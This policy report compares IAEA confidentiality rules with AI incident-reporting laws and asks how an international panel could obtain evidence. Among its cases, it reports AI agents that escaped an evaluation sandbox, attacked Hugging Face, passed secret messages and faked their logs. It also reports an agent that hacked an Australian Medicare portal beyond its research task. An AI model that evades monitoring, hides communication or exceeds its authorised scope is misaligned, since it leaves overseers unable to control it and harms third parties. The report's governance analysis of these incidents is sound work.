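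The director general reports to the Board, which decides whether a country has complied. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board can act, including by reporting the country to the UN Security Council, if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to weapons. The Board doesn't have to find that diversion took place. Without that rule, a government could protect itself by withholding evidence.

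### Four layers of secrecy rules

The agency has added to its confidentiality rules each time it has gained new kinds of access:

| Text | Handling secrets | Publishing information |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article VII.F (1957) | Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information | The article sets no separate rule |
| 1965 safeguards system (extended in 1966 and 1968) | Only staff who need the information for their work may have it | The Board can publish summary lists, but anything more also needs the agreement of the countries concerned |
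| Standard agreement, INFCIRC/153 (1972) | The same limit on staff access | Even a summary needs the agreement of the countries concerned |
| Additional Protocol, Article 15 (1997) | The agency must have a strict written regime, including procedures for breaches | The rule in the main agreement still applies |

The Statute forbids staff from disclosing confidential information, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", as quoted by Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021). An inspector can therefore report a finding to a superior but not to a newspaper.

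The 1972 text made publication harder just as inspections were expanding. The earlier rules often applied to a particular reactor or shipment, while the new agreements covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. In return for wider access, governments gained the right to refuse publication of summaries of their information, which the Board could previously have published without asking them.

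Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the Board to approve the secrecy regime and review it periodically. The regime must cover the agency's terms of employment for its staff. Iran described some of the details in a letter that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). By Iran's account, a country can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency cannot then declassify it without that country's consent. Staff still owe a duty of secrecy after they leave, and must confirm that they are not taking any confidential safeguards documents with them.

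The simplest protection is to collect less. Under paragraph 8 of the standard agreement, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs. If the Korean plant's drawings are especially sensitive, the government can insist that inspectors read them in South Korea, so that no copy in Vienna can be stolen, provided the drawings stay available for inspectors to examine again.

The plant can also keep a secret production step hidden from inspectors. At the government's request, the agency can treat that step as a separate area for accounting. Inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out, and don't need to know what happens in between.

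Some military secrets stay outside the safeguards system. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material, and Rockwood notes that several countries wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. A country can remove material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use after making an arrangement with the agency. The agency learns how much material the country is removing, but it cannot make its agreement conditional on classified knowledge of the military work.

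### Choosing inspectors and managing visits

Governments can also refuse particular inspectors. The agency sends the name, nationality and qualifications of each candidate, and under the standard agreement the government has 30 days to answer. The Additional Protocol speeds this up by treating three months of silence as acceptance. A government can still withdraw its approval later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board.

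Iran has used this power. In its 2025 assessment, the agency complained that Iran had removed experienced inspectors in a way that undermined its work. Iran replied that it had a sovereign right to do so and had acted in response to a political move by three European countries. It added that 125 inspectors worked in the agency's Iran office at the end of 2024. That figure does little to answer the complaint about lost experience, since a new inspector may take years to learn how a complicated plant works.

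Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a country can ask for "managed access", which means a visit under conditions that prevent the spread of weapons knowledge, meet safety or security rules, or protect commercial secrets. The Korean plant might cover a control panel or take inspectors along a route that avoids a new machine. But the conditions may not stop inspectors from doing what they must to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material. If inspectors can settle a question only by looking behind the cover, a commercial secret is not enough reason to refuse them.

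A 2008 dispute with Iran shows how hard it can be to agree on such conditions. The agency was investigating whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, and Iran said that answering would expose sensitive information about its conventional forces and missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency offered several ways for Iran to show that the work was not nuclear without revealing those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Iran was protecting conventional military secrets or hiding nuclear work.

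Even when a government is willing to cooperate, its secrecy laws may forbid a company to show inspectors a classified document. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses this with a rule specific to the IAEA, *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Once the NRC has authorised the disclosure in writing, a company must let an authorised IAEA representative see classified national security information that is relevant to a visit or inspection. The rule does not give access to Restricted Data, a separate legal category that includes nuclear weapon design.

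A company can give the IAEA copies of documents only if the NRC's authorisation allows it and the documents carry a special marking. For five years, the company must keep a record of every document it released and the kinds of document the visitor saw. If something later leaks, investigators can at least find out whether the IAEA had it. A separate NRC rule covers requests to prevent sensitive information from being physically transferred to the IAEA. In deciding on these requests, the NRC weighs the owner's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate, and considers the IAEA's duty to protect secrets.

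### What the Board and the public see

The IAEA gives different audiences different amounts of detail about inspectors' findings. The South Korean government receives the results for each part of its plant. The Board may receive specific information about the country, but only as much as the agency must share to do its own job. In an uneventful year, the public gets little more than a one-sentence conclusion that the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

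The agency can also publish a negative conclusion while keeping the evidence confidential. On June 9, 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in a public statement that the agency could not assure anyone that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful unless Iran helped resolve the open questions (IAEA, 2025). The detailed report behind that statement was still restricted.

Much more detail comes out later. The June 2026 report on Iran is dated June 4 and marked "For official use only," but the Board lifted the restriction on June 10. The report estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It also names the facilities where Iran had kept nuclear material. The Board had asked for this level of detail in a resolution the previous November.

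In its 2021 letter, Iran argued that such publication breaks its safeguards agreement. The agreement allows the Board to publish "summarized information" on nuclear material if the countries concerned agree, and Iran said its consent was required. It also cited a supplementary text under which the agency may publish a list of facilities and the amounts and types of material in effective kilograms, but the agency was publishing some quantities to the gram.

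The agreement's wording gives Iran a good argument. It lets the agency give the Board specific information, but does not clearly let the Board publish that information over a country's objection. But a country that could veto every report on its own conduct would have little reason to allow unfavorable ones. The Statute also lets the agency report non-compliance to all its members and to the UN, so a country that breaks the rules cannot expect full secrecy.

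Readers also would not know what material a total in effective kilograms represented unless the agency gave the level of enrichment. A total of 15 effective kilograms could mean about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, or about 42 kg enriched to 60%, which is much closer to weapons use.

Researchers have complained that the agency publishes too little. McIntosh and Burr found in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that some papers open to readers in American and British archives were still closed at the agency's headquarters. Even the agency's 1996 policy on transparency had been secret for 19 years.

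Governments have some reason to accept conclusions they cannot fully check. The inspectors work for the IAEA rather than for a rival country, and the country under inspection can send officials to accompany them. Some governments can also compare the agency's findings with their own intelligence. In June 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States praised the agency's work as professional, independent and impartial in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Their praise is weak evidence of impartiality, because the findings supported their own position and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Acceptance by Iran, which the findings went against, would have been stronger evidence, but Iran did not accept them.

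### Leaks and accusations

Iran has complained about leaks since at least September 2005, when it told the agency that Western media always obtained confidential reports before the Board met. It also asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. By 2021 it was also blaming the website the agency uses to distribute reports. Iran said more than 1,000 people from all the member countries had accounts, including some who no longer worked at their countries' missions.

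Iran made 13 proposals in the 2021 letter. It wanted the agency to share Iran's confidential information only with Board members, leave detailed inspection results out of its reports and get Iran's consent before publishing them. It also asked the agency to consider a commission, like the one at the international chemical weapons agency, that would monitor confidentiality, settle disputes about it and recommend improvements. Some of these ideas would be sensible for any organisation that handles secrets. But leaving out detailed inspection results would make it harder for the Board to judge whether Iran was complying.

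The leaks are well established. ARY News' *Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) shows that Reuters had seen the IAEA's assessment of Iran by May 31, 2025, the day the IAEA sent it to member countries. On June 6, three days before the Board's meeting began, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, published an analysis that quoted the assessment. IAEA staff may not have been responsible, since any of the many governments that receive the reports could pass one to a journalist.

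The same report said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that Grossi said the incident dated back several years. If the documents showed what inspectors suspected, Iran could have prepared its answers before they asked.

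Iran denied wrongdoing. In its June 2025 reply, it called paragraph 60 of the report, which appears to contain this finding, slander without proof and demanded that the agency withdraw it. The agency made the finding formally and in strong terms, but the agency is also a party to the dispute.

Iran's claim that the agency deliberately gives its secrets to enemies is different from the complaint about press leaks, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor, had promised Iranian lawmakers after the 2015 nuclear deal that the agency would not disclose confidential information, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*. Iran returned to the subject in autumn 2026:

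- In September, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said some countries were using agency reports to build legal cases against other states, according to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026). This is a complaint about use limitation, and it does not require anyone to have leaked a secret.
- In November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, went further and accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* and Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) both report the accusation, which remains an allegation.

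### Inspections before and after the attacks

Iran began restricting inspections years before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. The table lists the main changes and the reasons the agency or Iran gave for them. The last two rows come from *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) and *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), both published by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

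| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol | The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran said the European parties had not kept their commitments |
| June 2025 | The agency withdrew its inspectors | Their safety during Israeli and US attacks |
| February 2, 2026 | Iran said it could not apply safeguards normally | The attacks, continuing threats and its own security |
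| February 28, 2026 | The agency stopped verification work again | New US and Israeli attacks |
| August 2026 | Iran refused inspections of damaged sites | The lack of an approved protocol for wartime conditions |
| September 2026 | Iran rejected a return to routine inspections | "Continuous aggression" |

Iran did not give leaks as the main reason for any of these steps, but the attacks made its secrecy concerns more serious. An inspector's report on which equipment had survived, or where the uranium was now, could help an attacker choose the next targets, and the Board might publish it within a week. That risk is a good reason to restrict the details, whether or not anyone at the agency has ever passed secrets to Iran's enemies. It doesn't show that agency data guided the earlier attacks.

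Under the standard agreement, if unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, the country and the IAEA must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job. Iran and the IAEA tried to do so in Cairo on September 9, 2025, when they agreed on procedures for inspections after the attacks. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated on November 20, the same day the Board passed its resolution demanding regular reports. The IAEA maintains that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

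Iran's argument that inspections are impracticable is stronger for some sites than for others. The agency counted 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not affected. It inspected one of them, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on June 1–3, 2026, even though Iran had reported attacks on the site that March and April. Inspectors had no access to any of Iran's other declared facilities in the period the June report covers.

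The agency told the Board that it had been unable to fulfil its safeguards duties for Iran's declared facilities and the material in them, except at Bushehr. It said it could no longer tell how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, but it did not say that Iran had diverted uranium to weapons. Iran's foreign minister had said in March that the uranium was under rubble from the 2025 attacks, which the agency could not check.

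The IAEA could not even inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, because it did not know exactly where the plant was. It had arranged to examine the plant's design in June 2025 but cancelled the visit when the attacks began. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that the plant had also been attacked, but did not say whether the plant had held nuclear material.

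## What AI regulators hold and whom the law lets them tell

No treaty requires governments to declare anything about AI to an international body, whereas safeguards agreements require them to declare uranium. An international assessment would have to get its confidential evidence from national and regional authorities, most of which have barely started to collect it. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could enforce its rules from August. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

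### What reaches the authorities

The laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers identify these companies mainly by how much computation went into training their models. The EU's threshold, 10^25 arithmetic operations, is a tenth of California's. Most of the table comes from a comparison that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, updated in July 2026.

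| Law | Who reports | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | The same, if yearly revenue is above $500 million | Summaries of risks from using their own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same office |
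| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers above 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Safety framework and a report on each model | Model report due before the model goes on the EU market | European AI Office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The same | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | European AI Office |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
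| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Much as in California | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

California law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which broadly means more than 50 people killed or injured or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

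The report can be very short. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A valid drug report can be just as short, but the drug form has room for far more detail. A California developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

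If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore not be the first to hear about the worst incidents.

The internal-use summaries could be more valuable to an assessor than the incident reports, because they concern systems that outsiders cannot use. But the state gets only a summary of the developer's own assessment. The developer can also propose its own timetable, according to the state's page on the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A large developer that fails to file faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue a developer needs to count as large.

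The EU collects far more. Its AI Act is binding, and companies may sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory sends a report on how the model is built and what it can do to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The company must also justify accepting the remaining risks and describe what outside testers did.

The deadline for a serious incident depends on the harm:

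- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Signatories send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must trace the chain of events and analyse the root cause. California's four items don't cover why an incident happened, so the AI Office should have much better records.

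OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least the safety part of the code. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies. According to EU guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the Commission demand documents and test models itself.

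Chinese developers report to their own authorities, mainly about content. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, cites a 2023 regulation that requires providers to remove unlawful material and report it, along with any misuse by users. The institute notes that this requirement is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. One Chinese company, Z.ai, told the institute that it also had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular dangers, such as biological or cyber risks.

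Governments get other evidence only when companies agree to provide it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release under voluntary arrangements, and neither can compel a developer to hand one over. The Future of Life Institute reviewed companies' commitments in late 2025. It found that Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than a certain level of protection, and that Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information about some dangerous models. It found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. In October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a new framework from President Trump. Duball describes it as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

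### The attack that California's law did not catch

California's law had its first big test in July 2026, when agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

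Nobody died, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, so most of the definition does not apply. It is harder to tell whether the deception category applies. In an investigation published later in August, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exclusion, for tests designed to make a model deceive, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

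The state still has a reasonable case, because the statute also requires that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it did. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The state may therefore hold few incident reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. An assessor who obtained every incident report in California would have no formal report of the year's best-known AI incident unless OpenAI had volunteered one. Officials may still have known about it informally. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, as KQED reported, that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

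California's attorney general, a separate office, tried to compel disclosure by serving a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October. The attorney general alleges that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may dispute this account of its answers. The dispute was in court by mid-November, when LAist published *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Collecting data by subpoena is slow when it leads to a lawsuit.

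The definition could widen. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law after the attack. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Some of those ideas are coming back:

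- On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent verification bodies and auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) says the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 2029.
- Later that month he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.
- In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

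Better reporting would give California more to share, but another government would still need a lawful way to get it.

### Whom California may tell

Suppose a developer tells California that its model disabled the company's monitoring, and Japan's government asks for a copy of the report because Japanese hospitals use the same model. California's Office of Emergency Services is the home authority, so it needs a legal gateway to share the report.

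Under subdivision (e) of the incident-reporting section, the office or the attorney general "may transmit" incident reports to the state Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign regulators or international bodies. Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

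The legislators listed four recipients and left out foreign governments, so they presumably did not expect reports to go to Japan. The subdivision does not say that officials may tell only these four, and a bold lawyer could argue that the office remains free to help Japan, but an official holding a developer's secrets has good reason to be cautious. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so Japan could not get one by filing a records request.

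The gateway is narrower still for the internal-use summaries. Subdivision (e) covers incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns, but does not mention the summaries. A separate provision limits access to reports on internal use to staff who specifically need to know. The section therefore names no outside recipient for the summaries, which are the documents an assessor would most like to read.

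Japan's best chance of getting the incident report is indirectly, through the US federal government. California can give the report to federal officials, and the section doesn't require them to get California's consent before passing it on. They would still have to follow federal secrecy rules, and the US government would have to be willing to share it.

Developers could also end up reporting to the federal government rather than California. The state may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so an assessment body that had negotiated with the state for access might not get the newest reports.

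The public may eventually get some totals, because from January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even a bare count would answer Bauer-Kahan's question about whether anyone is reporting.

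New York and Illinois will have no reports under their new laws to share until January. Illinois will also require some evidence to be made public, so regulators will not need a legal gateway to share it. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety procedures but does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

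### What Europe's Article 78 allows

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act provides a way to share confidential information with foreign regulators. It first requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Article 55 extends the same protection to files on the riskiest general-purpose models.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

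The Commission may share information but doesn't have to, so it can decline a request that meets every condition. The EU's drug law, by contrast, names WHO and requires the medicines agency to send its reports there.

The wording also matters for who can ask:

- A foreign AI regulator qualifies, once it has an arrangement with the EU.
- California's Office of Emergency Services is a harder case. It receives reports under a statute, but it belongs to a US state, and lawyers could disagree about whether that makes it a regulatory authority of a third country.
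- The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models and do not regulate anyone. On a strict reading they do not qualify, although they have some of the best-informed staff in any government.
- The UN scientific panel is neither a regulator nor part of a country's government. Paragraph 5 gives it nothing.

The panel's exclusion may have been an oversight, since the Act became law in 2024, a year before the General Assembly created the panel. But the Act's drafters did not include any international organisation, although the drafters of the drug law had included one.

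Article 78(2) also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. An assessor looking for trends needs old incidents as well as new ones, but the AI Office might already have deleted the old ones, as the paragraph requires. The code of practice requires developers to keep their own incident records for at least five years. Article 78(4) preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. This would help an authority that already has a power to warn, but it does not create a new power.

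The Commission could still publish totals or general findings that reveal no company's secrets, but it would have to word them carefully because there are only a handful of large developers.

### The channels that exist

The main channel between governments' AI specialists is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

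Members mostly share methods. They compare ways of testing models and run joint exercises to find out why two institutes can get different scores for the same model. For the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. This was sensible because nobody needed permission to share confidential information, but it also means the exercise provides little evidence about whether the members could handle a confidential file together.

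The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published accounts of the results. The developers had agreed to give both institutes access, so neither government had to pass the other information it had obtained using legal powers. The same method could work for an assessment body for as long as developers saw some advantage in it.

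The network has a mission statement but no treaty. Membership gives no member a right to another's files. It also cannot add a recipient to California's list or make a testing institute a regulator under Article 78. The UN panel complained that government experts depend on what developers choose to share, and this applies to most of the network's members.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how much they use it. If the agreement works, these competitors may learn of a dangerous flaw before any government does.

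In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. This channel has a different purpose, most obviously to prevent misunderstandings. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack. He said people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, the US government would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it.

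A message like that needs very little evidence, and neither government would have to hand over a company's test results. But the US government can only explain an incident it knows about. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the government would have to hear about the incident from the company, from a state such as California, or from the Chinese ministry itself.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach

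In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
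|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent, asked to research medical spending, hacks the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | Nobody new, because the email goes unnoticed |
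| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the website has a flaw | The same team and some of the agency's executives |
| About September 19 | News reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

By September 24 the public also knew about the incident from news reports, including *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

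OpenAI's email is the first notice to any authority in the Information Age timeline, and probably no law required an earlier one. There is therefore no good reason to think that a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels held a report all summer that its secrecy law stopped it from sharing with Australia.

California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt. New York's law was not in force. The EU requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, but its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the company could argue that the definition did not cover it. The victim was also in a distant country.

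If all three laws had applied and the clock had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 15 under New York's law, August 17 under the EU's and August 27 under California's. Even under California's deadline, a regulator would have heard about the breach two weeks before Services Australia got its email. But no deadline could have shortened the almost eight weeks between the breach and August 12, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

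The report would also have gone to the wrong country. California could have told the US federal government, but Australia is not on the list of recipients its law allows. The AI Office could have looked for an Australian regulatory authority to share with under Article 78, but Australia had no dedicated AI regulator, and Services Australia is a benefits agency, not a regulator. In practice, a European official who wanted to stop the next break-in would probably have skipped Article 78 and asked a cybersecurity agency to call its Australian counterpart, since the Australian government at first needed only the website's address and a description of the vulnerability.

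Australia caused some of the delay itself. The email sat for about a day and a half in an inbox meant for the public, then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which represents the country among the world's AI testers, heard no sooner than the politicians did. A named contact at each company and each government might have fixed that, but a treaty would not have.

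ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported on November 10 that the government plans to create a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that it would come with "significant penalties". Legislation could follow in 2027. A dedicated regulator would give foreign authorities a contact in Australia and could sign a confidentiality arrangement with the EU.

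The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One of them commits it only to "consider" compulsory AI safety reports with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government writes its own form and secrecy rule, several countries could hold files on the same incident that nobody is allowed to compare.

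The Australian government published the review's recommendations but kept the findings secret. An international panel that wanted to learn from the breach would have to ask the government for those findings.

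## How AI evidence differs from drug, bank and nuclear data

Even if every AI regulator had a legal gateway that named the UN panel, the panel's evidence would be quite unlike drug reports or bank returns. It would come from a handful of companies, most of them in two rival countries. There is no agreement on what to count, and some details would help an attacker even with every name removed.

### A total that gives away its parts

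Adding up figures hides individual firms only when there are plenty of them. Suppose a regulator announces that the four frontier developers it covers reported 20 incidents last year. Each developer can subtract its own reports from the total:

| Developer | Reports it filed | What it learns about the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | They filed 8 between them |
| B | 5 | They filed 15 |
| C | 2 | They filed 18 |
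| D | 1 | They filed 19 |

Developer A learns the most because it filed the most reports. If B and C publish their own figures to show how open they are, A can also work out that D filed exactly one report, and D can't prevent this.

Updating the total can also reveal details of a late report. If D files another report and the regulator raises the total to 21, anyone who kept the first total can see that one report came in between the two announcements. If the regulator also breaks the total down by type, and "loss of control" goes from three to four, readers can tell that the new report was about loss of control, and some may remember a news story that fits.

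The Basel Committee took a similar risk when it reissued a monitoring report after one jurisdiction corrected its data. But the report covered 116 large banks, so a reader comparing the two versions would have had trouble telling which bank's data had changed.

A regulator could publish a range instead. If it published "16 to 25 incidents", A would learn only that the others together filed between 4 and 13, and D's late report would not change the range. But the range would also hide a rise of more than half, from 16 to 25. A rise from 25 to 26 would still reveal the new report, because the published range would change.

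Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, propose another way to hide firms' identities, in a worldwide database of AI failures in financial trading. Only regulators would file reports, and they would leave out dates and give percentages instead of amounts. An entry might record that AI trades moved a price by 7%. The researchers found meaningful patterns in 2,999 incidents, but these were synthetic, so the test is weak evidence of whether a rival with inside knowledge could recognise a real firm. Without dates, users of the database also couldn't see whether failures were becoming more common.

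One advantage of having few firms is that officials could read every report. VigiBase needs statistics because nobody can read its 42 million reports, but a few officials could read 20 in a day. They would learn more from how each failure happened than from the total number of failures, so an AI assessment has more to gain from seeing full reports than from better ways of publishing counts.

The regulator could also name the firms, as the Basel Committee does when it scores the largest banks. But unlike a bank's size, a high incident count makes a developer look careless, even though it may only have searched harder for incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company could therefore cut its count considerably by discouraging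 staff from reporting incidents.

### What counts as one incident

A kilogram of uranium is the same in South Korea as in Iran, but definitions of an AI incident differ even on whether anyone has to be harmed. The table shows how four definitions, taken from a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, apply to some made-up events. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, and the OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

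| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act ("serious incident") | California ("critical safety incident") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts to delete a hospital's records, but a technician stops it in time | Yes | No | No | No |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice leads to one death | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, which greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody is hurt | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |

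New York has adopted California's definition, so those two states should at least be able to compare their files.

Even regulators that define an incident the same way may count incidents differently. Suppose a faulty update makes a coding agent delete files 300 times at 40 companies. Regulators could count that as one incident, 40 or 300. A competitor's agent with five unrelated faults that each cause one accident would look worse if regulators count faults and far better if they count accidents. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an unsolved problem.

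Public databases of AI incidents have no common template, so they record different information. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with its main rival, AIAAIC, in May 2024. The first held 657 incidents and the second 905, but they had only six data fields in common. AIAAIC's entries included a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures, which may not count as an incident under other definitions.

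Drug reactions also lacked agreed names until people built the dictionaries that VigiBase relies on. Banks had clear legal definitions of a loan and still sent supervisors poor data for years. So the lack of agreed units for AI evidence is a reason to expect a slow start, but not to give up.

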